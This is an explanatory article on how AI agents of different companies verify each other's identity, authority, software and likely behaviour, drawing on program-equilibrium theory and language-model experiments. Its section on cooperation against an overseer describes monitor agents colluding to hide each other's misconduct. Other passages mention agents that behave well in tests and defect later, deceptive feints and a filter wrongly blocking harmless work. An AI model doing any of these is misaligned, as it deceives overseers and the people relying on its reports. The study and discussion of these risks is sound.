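# How autonomous agents can verify what other agents are doing

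## What one agent may need to know about another

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans, acts through tools and reacts to results with little human direction. Most agents in business still work inside one company or answer its customers within tight limits, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The Gradient Institute prepared that report for the Australian government after talking to companies that use agents. Some agents now deal with agents run by other people and companies, where the usual way of learning what an agent did, reading its records, no longer works. Verification between agents concerns what reasons one agent, or the people behind it, can have to believe another agent's claims about itself and its actions.

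Suppose a traveller's agent asks a hotel's agent for a refundable room under 400 dollars. Different companies built the two agents, which have never dealt with each other and cannot inspect each other's internal workings. The hotel could hold a room for a booking that nobody will pay for. The traveller could lose up to 400 dollars if the hotel does not exist or the rate is not actually refundable.

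Marketplace's *What role will AI play in travel and hospitality?* (2026) describes travellers who already let chatbots suggest hotels, and hotels that use AI to answer the front-desk phone. But traffic from large language models accounts for less than 1% of room nights at the travel company Booking Holdings, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*. United Airlines blocks unauthorised outside agents from booking its flights, and JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from acting in customer accounts. Companies impose such bans partly to keep control of their customers, but a ban is also the only option left to a company that cannot tell a good outside agent from a bad one.

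Before either agent in the hotel case commits to anything, it has reason to ask five things about the other:

- Who is this? (authentication)
- For whom does it act, and with what authority? (authorisation)
- What software is running? (attestation)
- What has it done? (logging and reputation)
- What will it do? (no single mechanism)

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Most of the mechanisms use the same few pieces of cryptography. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a quite different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match a given hash. If the hotel publishes the hash of its cancellation policy, for example, the traveller's agent can hash the copy it received and compare the two hashes to see whether the text has changed.

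A digital signature needs a pair of long, matching numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. Software uses the private key to attach a mark to a message. Nobody without that key could produce the mark, but anyone with the public key can check it. So if the hotel's agent signs "one room, 3 March, 380 dollars, refundable until noon", the traveller's agent can later show that the offer came from the holder of the hotel's key and that nobody altered the price. The signature does not make the offer true. Reid and colleagues point out that a company that signs a record of its agents' actions commits itself to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the actions took place.

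A public key is a number and doesn't by itself identify its holder. A certificate is a statement that a particular key belongs to a particular holder, signed by a party that others already trust (a certificate authority). For example, a hotel group might certify that a given key belongs to its booking agent until 31 December.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines all of this in a design for agents of different companies. Each agent's identifier is the hash of its public key, so nobody can simply pick an identifier that belongs to someone else. The agent signs each request, and the receiver checks the signature and checks that the key matches the identifier in the agent's certificate. The receiver also checks that an authority it accepts signed the certificate, that this authority belongs to the organisation the certificate names, that the certificate's dates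 are valid, and that nobody has revoked it. In the paper's simulation, when the software did not check dates, only the language model could refuse an expired certificate, and it did so 54% of the time. With the date check, the software refused every time.

### What each mechanism answers

Authentication shows that a message comes from the holder of a particular agent identifier, a name or key that lets others recognise an agent or one running copy of it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent from an agent instance, a running copy with its own user, memory, tools and history. The distinction matters because thousands of travellers may use the same product, so a hotel that knows only the product's name knows very little about a particular booking.

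Authorisation concerns what an agent is permitted to do for its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Here the principals are the traveller and the hotel company. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the common law of agency, under which an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and asks how much discretion an instruction leaves an AI agent. Kolt raises this as a concern for the principal. The hotel shares the concern but has less information, for example about whether the traveller's request for a "refundable" rate covers one that the hotel refunds in vouchers. The technical answer is delegation, a checkable grant of limited authority from a principal to an agent or from one agent to another. Several protocols for delegation now exist.

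An agent's spending authority can change after the agent last checked it. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars, then realises it meant 10,000 and corrects the limit in its own system. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it closes the deal above the corrected limit. The seller would face a dispute even if it had authenticated the agent flawlessly.

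The seller also needs to know who is responsible for the agent if there is a dispute. AI agents are not legal persons, so Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a human or a company that can be held responsible for them. The link need not be public. A third party could hold the traveller's name and release it only if, for example, the dispute goes to court.

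Attestation, in the strict sense, is a signed statement about which software a machine is running, usually rooted in hardware, though some writers use the word for any checkable claim about an agent. Nguyen and Husain show why checking an agent's identity cannot establish what software it is running. In one of their simulated attacks, somebody replaces the model behind an agent but leaves its key and certificate unchanged, so every identity check passes. The attack succeeded every time until the receiver also compared the running model with the approved one, after which it never succeeded. The result is good evidence that an agent's identity and its software need separate checks, but weak evidence that a hotel could check a stranger's agent this way, because the whole simulation ran in one process and the check compared values directly, with no signed report from a distant machine.

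The two sources of information about an agent's past are logs and reputation. A log is a record, kept by whoever runs the agent, of what the agent received and did. A tamper-evident log, often built from linked hashes or Merkle trees, lets others detect later changes or deletions, but whoever keeps it can still leave events out. Reputation comes from other parties' ratings, such as hotels' ratings of the travellers' agents they have dealt with or guests' ratings of a hotel, and these ratings can be invented. Reputation also requires lasting identifiers, since an agent with a bad reputation can otherwise return under a new name.

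Finally, an agent may need to predict what another will do, and all the evidence for this is indirect. A good record can mislead, because an agent may build up trust so that it can defect when the stakes are highest, as Reid and colleagues describe. Tests can show that an agent has an ability, but not that it lacks one it has reason to hide. Knowing the exact software narrows the possibilities, but the same model with the same instructions may respond differently in a different conversation.

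Another approach is to reduce the need for prediction. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) describes a demonstration much like the hotel case, in which a consumer's agent deals with a fictional inn's agent. Neither agent sets the price. The consumer sets a mandate, the inn submits a sealed bid, and a fixed program called the Arbiter checks whether the two are compatible. The consumer must approve before any money moves. Neither side has to predict what the other's language model will do, but both have to trust whoever runs the Arbiter. Cognizant was demonstrating its own design, and the demonstration shows that the arrangement can run but leaves open how it would fare against people trying to cheat it.

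### Who controls the machine

So far "the traveller's agent" has stood for several parties. The agent is the software itself, and the traveller is its principal. The operator is the company that sets the agent up and offers it as a service. The host is whoever controls the computer on which the agent runs. One company may be both operator and host, or the operator may rent machines from a cloud provider. A traveller who runs a downloaded agent on a laptop is principal, operator and host.

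The host matters because it can usually access everything the agent has, including its private key. Suppose the hotel's agent runs on the servers of a booking platform that earns more from a rival hotel. The platform could change the 380-dollar offer to 420 and sign it with the hotel's key. The traveller's checks so far would not catch the change, because the signature would verify and the certificate would be valid.

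*VET Your Agent* (2025) treats this malicious host as the adversary and separates two goals. Its framework meets the first, which is to authenticate outputs. A verifier, the party that checks the evidence, can confirm that an output fits the agent's declared configuration, and the host cannot pass off one that does not. The framework does not meet the larger goal of keeping the host from influencing the agent covertly, such as by suppressing messages or manipulating their timing. In the hotel case, the platform could no longer forge the 420-dollar offer, but it could still withhold the real offer until the traveller's agent had booked elsewhere, and every message that did arrive would be genuine. Nguyen and Husain leave the problem out of their simulation, in which they say no separate, untrusted party produces the measurements.

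### Three settings

How much of this a verifier can check depends on what it can demand from the other agent. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum level of shared governance between any two of their agents.

The easiest setting is a single organisation that governs all the agents, such as a hotel chain whose pricing agent talks to its reservations agent. Trust here rests on knowing where the agents came from. The chain chose both agents and can read both sets of logs, test the agents together and switch either one off.

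Verification gets harder when several organisations share a set of rules, as when hotels and travel agents sign up to one booking platform. No company can inspect another's agent, and their logs stay separate unless somebody builds a shared identity system to connect them. Two companies can also use the same word to mean different things within the same message format. The report's examples are "deadline" and "authorised", and "refundable" would be another. Nor can a company undo a booking by itself once the other has acted on it. This setting is manageable because the members have an agreement, which can oblige them to sign their records, take part in joint tests and accept a procedure for disputes.

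On the open internet nobody has that power. A commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents, but an agent that somebody runs at home has no issuer and isn't required to find one. The technical standards for credentials are mature, but in August 2026 Reid and colleagues found no issuer that everyone trusts, comparable to Let's Encrypt, the free certificate authority that helped make encrypted web connections nearly universal. Without one, a single party can easily pose as many to sway a rating or a vote, which is called a Sybil attack. A fraudulent hotel could register fifty agents and have them praise it. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. That ratio shows how easy it is to create many identities there, but not how many people did so to deceive. Reid and colleagues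 conclude that trust in this setting is "verified or absent", and that an organisation does best to treat every stranger as a possible adversary.

### Where the discussion began

The current discussion goes back to January 2024, when Chan, Ezell and colleagues published *Visibility into AI Agents*, which proposed three measures. Agent identifiers would indicate whether an agent, and perhaps which one, is involved in an interaction, and could carry an "agent card" with details such as its tools, its goals and the people responsible for it. Real-time monitoring would flag or block bad behaviour as it happens, without needing to store the interaction. Activity logs would record inputs and outputs so that investigators could trace a harm afterwards. Most of this relied on the operator, who already sees the inputs and outputs. *Visibility into AI Agents* acknowledged that people who run their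 own agents would escape these measures, and it raised privacy objections that such proposals still face.

The 2024 paper dates from a time when agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders send an agent to buy things, and both the shop and the bank can recognise that an agent made the purchase. The paper mostly dealt with what regulators, service providers and the public could see. A year later, Chan and colleagues turned to dealings between agents, observing that logins identify a user to a website but that nothing comparable existed between one agent and another.

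### Kinds of evidence

The strength of the evidence on these mechanisms depends largely on its source. Theorems about programs that read each other's code hold exactly, but under assumptions that real agents may not meet. Laboratory experiments show what particular language models did with information about one another, usually in simple games with small stakes. Published specifications define what compliant software must exchange, but don't show that anyone runs such software. Prototypes provide measurements of overhead and of resistance to chosen attacks, mostly made by the people who built them. Log designs offer precise guarantees, but only if someone checks the log. Incident investigations cover real failures, but there are few of them and they rely on whatever records survived. Field measurements count what agents on the open internet declare about themselves, which can differ from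 what they are. Privacy analyses examine what an observer could learn from the identifiers, proofs and logs, and so what the traveller reveals by proving anything to the hotel.

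## Theory: cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

An agent's next action is the hardest to establish of the five things another agent may need to know about it. Theorists have studied this problem by assuming that each agent can read the other's complete program before it acts. Real agents rarely have this access, but the theory still shows how useful perfect information about another agent would be, and how much of that benefit remains when the information is worse.

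### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose the traveller's agent can keep its booking (cooperate) or hold rooms at several hotels and drop all but one at the last minute (defect). The hotel's agent can keep the room free (cooperate) or sell it twice (defect). The table gives the payoffs, with the traveller's first.

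| | Hotel cooperates | Hotel defects |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Traveller defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game.

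Now suppose that each player submits a program to play for it. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could earn more by changing only its own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. Using programs changes the game because a player who switches programs also changes the other program's input, and so may change its decision.

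The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and trace it to work from the 1980s.

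CliqueBot is brittle, because one extra comment in the code is enough to end cooperation. Two hotels could write programs that behave identically in every situation and still defect against each other forever. A list of approved programs helps a little, but somebody has to decide in advance what belongs on it. Nguyen and Husain's check of a running model against an approved one would likewise reject a harmless update along with a malicious one.

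### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a proof. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot has unlimited time to look for the proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied a version with a limit, which they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It works like this:

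1. DUPOC reads the other program's code and forms the statement "this program, when it receives DUPOC's code, returns 'cooperate'".
2. It goes through every string of text up to *k* characters long, where *k* is a limit that its designer sets.
3. It runs a proof checker on each string, to test whether the string is a valid proof of the statement.
4. If a string passes, DUPOC cooperates. If it runs out of strings, it defects.

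A sound proof system cannot prove false statements, so DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. If a program always defects, DUPOC finds no proof that it will cooperate, and so defects. DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates if *k* allows a long enough proof. Ten characters would be too few even for a trivial case. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, should be plenty for a program that always gives the same answer.

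The outcome is much less obvious when DUPOC meets a copy of itself, but both copies cooperate once *k* is large enough. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which seems to create an endless chain that no finite proof could contain. In that case, both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome, and about 95% predicted defection.

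The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose that a proof system can establish, for some statement X, that "if X has a proof, then X is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove X itself. (This doesn't allow it to prove whatever one likes, since for a statement that it cannot prove, it cannot establish the "if" sentence either.) The Barasz and colleagues argument applies the theorem to two FairBots. Write A for "the first cooperates", B for "the second cooperates" and □ for "has a proof":

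- The code of the second program shows that □A → B, and the code of the first shows that □B → A.
- Together these give □(A and B) → (A and B). If there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
- This is the "if" sentence in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as X. So the system can prove that both cooperate.
- Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

Critch and colleagues also sketch how the proof avoids the endless chain. It uses a sentence about itself, Ψ, which reads "if the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate". If the programs verify Ψ, they can also verify that they have done so. Together, these two facts prove that the programs will cooperate, which makes them cooperate. Verifying Ψ therefore leads to cooperation, which is what Ψ states, so this argument proves Ψ. The programs can then verify Ψ, and they cooperate. Neither program has to trace the other's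 reasoning about its own reasoning. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that the proofs fit within *k* characters when *k* is large enough.

The same logic can produce defection. CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other because a proof of mutual defection is also self-fulfilling, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC and never exploits the other program. Critch and colleagues warn that two institutions that cooperate mainly because they know little about each other may start defecting once they become transparent to each other. They recommend that such institutions first consider adopting the DUPOC policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will.

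Unlike CliqueBot, a proof-based program can cooperate with one that somebody else wrote in another programming language. But it cooperates only when it can verify that the other program will too, so it treats a well-behaved program whose code is too tangled to verify like a defector. This gives developers a reason to make agents for such an environment easy to inspect.

These results don't identify one best program. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it misses 2 points that it could safely gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to gain those points. Before cooperating, it also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. But for any program, somebody can write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others.

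### Running the other program instead

A program can also predict another by running it. It gives the other program its own code as input and copies the result. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another one inside it, and neither program ever returns an answer.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses randomness to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability, ε, Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own code as input and copies the result. When two copies of the program meet, each simulation can start another, but at each level there is a chance of ε that the chain stops. With ε at 5%, the chain is about 20 levels deep on average. The innermost copy cooperates, the copy simulating it does the same, and so on up to the real game. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy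 for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

The drawback of this fix is that the program cooperates with a pure defector a fraction ε of the time. When ε is 5%, the defector averages 1.2 points, still far below the 3 it could earn by cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that this program and the proof-based kind also cooperate with each other, so the two agents don't need to agree on which method to use.

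*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) argues that simulation is more practical than proof because an agent only has to run the other program, not understand its code. The paper also describes how Oesterheld's method breaks down with three players when ε is small. Each simulation may have to run the two other programs, so it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and the number keeps growing. The paper proposes a more general program to deal with this.

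### When checking costs money

The results so far assume that both sides can read each other's code for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games where only one side can check the other, and must pay to do so. In its example, Alice has 100,000 dollars in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. An honest assistant would earn 50,000 dollars, which Alice and Bobble would split. But Bobble could tell the assistant to fake a malfunction and take all 150,000. Alice expects this and doesn't use the assistant, so nobody earns anything.

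Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code. For 7,000 dollars, Alice can have a programmer run the assistant in isolation and learn whether it will steal from her. This creates an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time, while Alice pays for the check five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. Checking saves Alice 100,000 dollars in 7% of cases, so on average it saves the 7,000 it costs. Cheating brings Bobble 150,000 dollars in the one case out of six that Alice doesn't check, an average of 25,000, which is the same as Bobble earns by being honest. Compared with no deal, Alice gains 16,250 dollars on average and Bobble 25,000. It is still also an equilibrium for Alice to stay away, so the option to check makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

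If the check cost only 1,000 dollars, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time, but Alice would still check five times out of six. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Between a finite number of tipping points, a change in the cost of checking affects only the inspected party's behaviour, so cheaper checks lead to less cheating but not to more checking.

Kovařík and colleagues also prove that, where a lack of trust in the inspected party is the only obstacle to a deal, a cheap enough check creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any they had before. In other games, checking can hurt both sides. Suppose two people are considering starting a business in which one of them would protect the profits with a password. If the other could simulate that person's choice of password, they would steal the money, so the first person would never agree to the business. Similarly,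 a hotel that could run the code of the traveller's agent would find its 400-dollar limit and charge exactly that. Kovařík and colleagues show that determining whether checking will help in an arbitrary game is computationally intractable in the worst case, under standard assumptions.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) points out that someone who wants others to trust their robot might make it easier to understand, or even cover part of the cost of simulating it.

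### How often a check must catch a defector

In practice, checks on another agent are often wrong. The calculation below is an original illustration, not taken from any of these papers, of how accurate a check must be to sustain cooperation in the hotel game above.

Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates unless it detects that the other program is a defector, and that it detects a defector with probability *q*. Two such programs earn 3 each. A player who submits a defector instead earns 1 if it is detected and 5 if it isn't, which averages 5 − 4*q*. Cooperation holds if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*q*, or *q* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so the programs must detect at least half of all defectors.

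False alarms raise the minimum *q*. Suppose each side independently mistakes an honest partner for a defector 10% of the time and defects in response. Two honest programs then both cooperate in 81% of their meetings. In 18%, one earns 5 and the other 0, and in 1% both earn 1. Each program averages 2.89 instead of 3, so *q* must be at least (5 − 2.89)/4, or about 0.53.

False alarms hardly change the share of defectors that a check must catch, partly because an agent that defects on a false alarm gets a payoff of 5. Nearly one in five meetings between honest agents still ends with an unjustified defection. The stakes affect the requirement more than false alarms do. If the payoff from a successful defection were 9 instead of 5, a check without false alarms would have to catch 75% of defectors. A check that is good enough for booking one night in a hotel may therefore be too weak for booking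 a conference, even if the other agent is the same.

### Partial transparency

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) presents a full model of imperfect information about programs. Each program comes from a fixed library and receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program in the library. The belief can range from identifying the opponent with certainty, as when programs read each other's code, to being the same whoever the opponent is, in which case the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In an earlier model, from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program received a single number measuring how similar the two programs were.

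To act on a belief, a program works out which candidates it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total reaches its caution level. At a caution level of 0.8, it must be at least 80% sure that it faces one of those candidates.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action, pure strategies can sustain only the equilibria of the original game, which here means mutual defection. Information about an agent therefore helps only if it reveals something about how the agent will behave. For example, if an agent can tell a test from a real deal, it can behave well in every test and badly afterwards, so the tests don't deter bad behavior.

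The main experiments use eight programs:

| Program | Rule | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | Both cooperate |
| DefectBot | Always defects | Both defect |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do to CooperateBot | Both cooperate |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do to DefectBot | Both defect |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | Both defect |
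| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent | Both cooperate |
| DUPOC | Defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | Cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection | Both defect |

Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when any two of these programs meet, using proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The work also settled an open question from Critch and colleagues about what DUPOC and CUPOD do when they meet. CUPOD is DUPOC with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, and making the same swap in any valid proof in the paper's proof system gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite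 actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

The outcomes of nine of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs are unproven because they depend on an unsolved problem in logic about how long a proof must be to show that another program's search will fail. Two of the nine involve the eight main programs. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer to the problem, then repeated the analysis with the other.

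The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When the programs see each other fully, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. The second is a single equilibrium in which both cooperate 11 times out of 18. In the third, both always defect. DUPOC is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

In a simulation of evolution, programs met at random, and each program's share of the population grew whenever it earned more than the average. All 1,000 random starting mixtures ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. With the other answer to the logic problem, 95.9% reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every run of the main analysis, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

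Duclaux and colleagues then varied how much the programs could see. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. Eight equally likely programs amount to three bits of uncertainty, so a transparency of 0.5 removes one and a half. In one version of the experiment, a program found it hard to tell apart opponents that behaved alike, and in the other, opponents with similar code. In both versions, full cooperation appeared abruptly once transparency reached a threshold:

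| Caution level | Threshold, similar behaviour | Threshold, similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the behaviour version with a caution level of 0.8, for example, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium exists and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. More transparency therefore raised both the cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation evolution selected.

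The Lean proofs make the outcomes of the individual pairings about as certain as anything in this field, given the assumption about the unsolved cases. The thresholds, however, come from computations on one library of eight programs with one set of payoffs. If the logic problem has the other answer, cooperation still arises at high transparency, but not through a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether a more informative signal always sustains at least as much cooperation.

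### Cooperation against an overseer

Cooperation benefits the traveller and the hotel, but Duclaux and colleagues present their result as a warning. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on agents that check one another, for instance by having one model monitor another's work or argue against it in front of a judge. If either agent could gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better when neither reports than when both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperation" means keeping quiet. Anything that helps the agents predict each other then helps them collude against the people who rely on the reports.

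The same could happen in a market. Two hotels' pricing agents that could read each other's code might each keep prices high after verifying that the other would do so too, and guests would pay more as a result. This puts verification between agents in some tension with oversight, because the attestations and published programs that help agents trust each other in legitimate business can also help them collude.

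It matters who receives the information. Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something a designer can set, and their model doesn't require agents to learn everything about each other that an overseer learns about them. Cognizant's Arbiter compares a consumer's mandate with a hotel's sealed bid, which shows that a third party can do some of the checking without revealing either side's information to the other. The theorem about undetectable swaps suggests another defence. If each agent could report the other without its visible program revealing this, mutual silence would no longer be an equilibrium.

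The argument shows that transparency can sustain collusion among small programs built to condition their behaviour on each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues expect the same of frontier language models but did not test any, so how much to worry is still a matter of judgement.

### Where the assumptions fail

The biggest gap is that nobody knows how to derive, from a model's weights, a short proof that an agent will honour a booking. The weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and a real agent's behaviour depends mostly on them. Proofs about ordinary code are also hard to produce. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) calls formal verification of a program written by a hostile author "hopeless in practice". It also describes an open tournament from 2013 in which programs of any kind received each other's source code. Analysing the code went so badly that the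 top three entries ignored it and played at random. DUPOC, too, has existed mainly on paper. Duclaux and colleagues prove what it would do because running its search is computationally impractical.

Simulation avoids the need for proof, but Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulated agent cannot tell a simulation from the real thing, which they expect to become harder to ensure as agents grow more capable. They also assume that the simulation predicts the exact action, which is unrealistic for a language model, whose answers are partly random and vary with the conversation. Randomness alone need not prevent cooperation. Critch and colleagues show that if two DUPOC-like programs each cooperate 95% of the time after proving that the other does so at least as often, both cooperate in at least 90% of their meetings.

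Both methods also assume that the code shown is the code that will run. Kovařík and colleagues note that the other party could hand over fake code or change it afterwards. Ruling this out requires evidence about the machine running the code. Companies may also be unwilling to show their agents' code and instructions, because doing so may reveal trade secrets or their bargaining position.

An agent today would more likely ask a language model what the other agent's code does and act on the answer. This method lacks the guarantee of a proof but works on almost any text. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) begins to test how well language models do it.

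## Laboratory experiments: how language-model agents use what they see of one another

### Reading the other agent's program

A language model can use another agent's program as evidence only if it understands the program. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, tests this understanding on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model sees only the source code and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct for about 88% of the programs, and for about 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that use randomness.

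The agent in the hotel game above would face a harder task, so this accuracy may not be enough there, even though a check had to catch only about half of all defectors. The people who wrote these programs weren't trying to fool a reader, and a program that cooperates with someone who always cooperates may still defect against everyone else. The accuracy figure also combines missed defectors with false alarms.

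Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had an open-weight model, Kimi K2, write programs of its own. In each of ten "meta-rounds", two agents each wrote a Python program to play ten rounds for them. Each program received the other's source code as input, and each agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it would help. They ran each pairing ten times in the Prisoner's Dilemma and ten times in a grid game where taking a coin of the opponent's colour costs the opponent two points.

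Agents with the cooperative instructions mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied its logic. Agents with the deceptive instructions tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead an opponent reading them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs got simpler over time as agents settled on variants of tit for tat.

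The programs also used the opponent's code most in the first meta-round and much less afterwards, when they relied mostly on the history of play. The agents themselves still paid attention to each other's programs between games, since more than 90% of later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one.

The paper reports average payoffs for each pairing but no rates of cooperation or exploitation, so it is hard to say how often reading the code led to either. All three types of agent generally earned the most against cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types. In an evolutionary simulation, cooperative populations and deceptive populations were each stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while pure score-maximisers took over the coin game. The main experiment has no comparison group that played without seeing code, so it cannot separate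 the effect of the code from that of the history.

### Reading a description instead of code

If a model is going to summarise the code anyway, the agents could exchange summaries instead. Glass builds a game around this idea. One player, the "dictator", has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary prose. A language model reads both documents, applies the dictator's strategy to the recipient and outputs the decision.

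Each of nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, as both dictator and recipient, for a total of 81 decisions. The dictator shared in 55 of them. Mirror, which shares only with recipients that would share with it, scored highest with 59 points. Generous, which always shares, came second to last with 48, and Selfish, which never shares, came last with 40.

An agent that inspects a text can ignore changes in wording as long as the meaning stays clear, whereas one extra comment in the code defeats CliqueBot. However, the agent can also misunderstand the text. Glass had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judge all 81 cases, and any two of them agreed on 94% to 98%. They disagreed on borderline questions, such as whether a strategy was too kind to defectors. Being misread can greatly reduce a strategy's payoff, because losing a share in this game lowers the payoff about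 five times as much as giving one away. Agents therefore have a reason to describe themselves plainly.

Circular conditions also work differently in prose. When Mirror meets Mirror, each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both refusing are consistent. DUPOC relies on Löb's theorem to resolve this circularity. Here the judging model decided that they share, and nothing in the documents guarantees that another model would decide the same.

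A safety filter may keep some judges from reading the document. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter wrongly blocked eight rounds involving one harmless strategy, so an older model decided them. A hotel whose agent had the same filter might turn away an honest customer.

The biggest difference is that every document in the game is binding, because the judge carries out the policy it describes. Outside the game, an agent may not follow the policy it describes in prose. None of the nine documents included an attempt to trick the judge, and the rules banned secret handshakes between strategies. The tournament is therefore good evidence that models can apply conditional strategies written in prose, but almost no evidence about how they would treat an unfamiliar agent's flattering description of itself.

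### Whether agents check what their peers tell them

Few controlled experiments test whether an agent checks a peer's claims when checking uses up resources. The clearest is in *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026). Four agents have to assemble a four-part password. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and for the other puzzles it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer. In each round an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to solve a teammate's puzzle itself, or submit a password. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it. If nobody submits a password, a random agent dies.

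Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it would be wrong. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games, so that general caution wouldn't be mistaken for distrust. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in the first game only |
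|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
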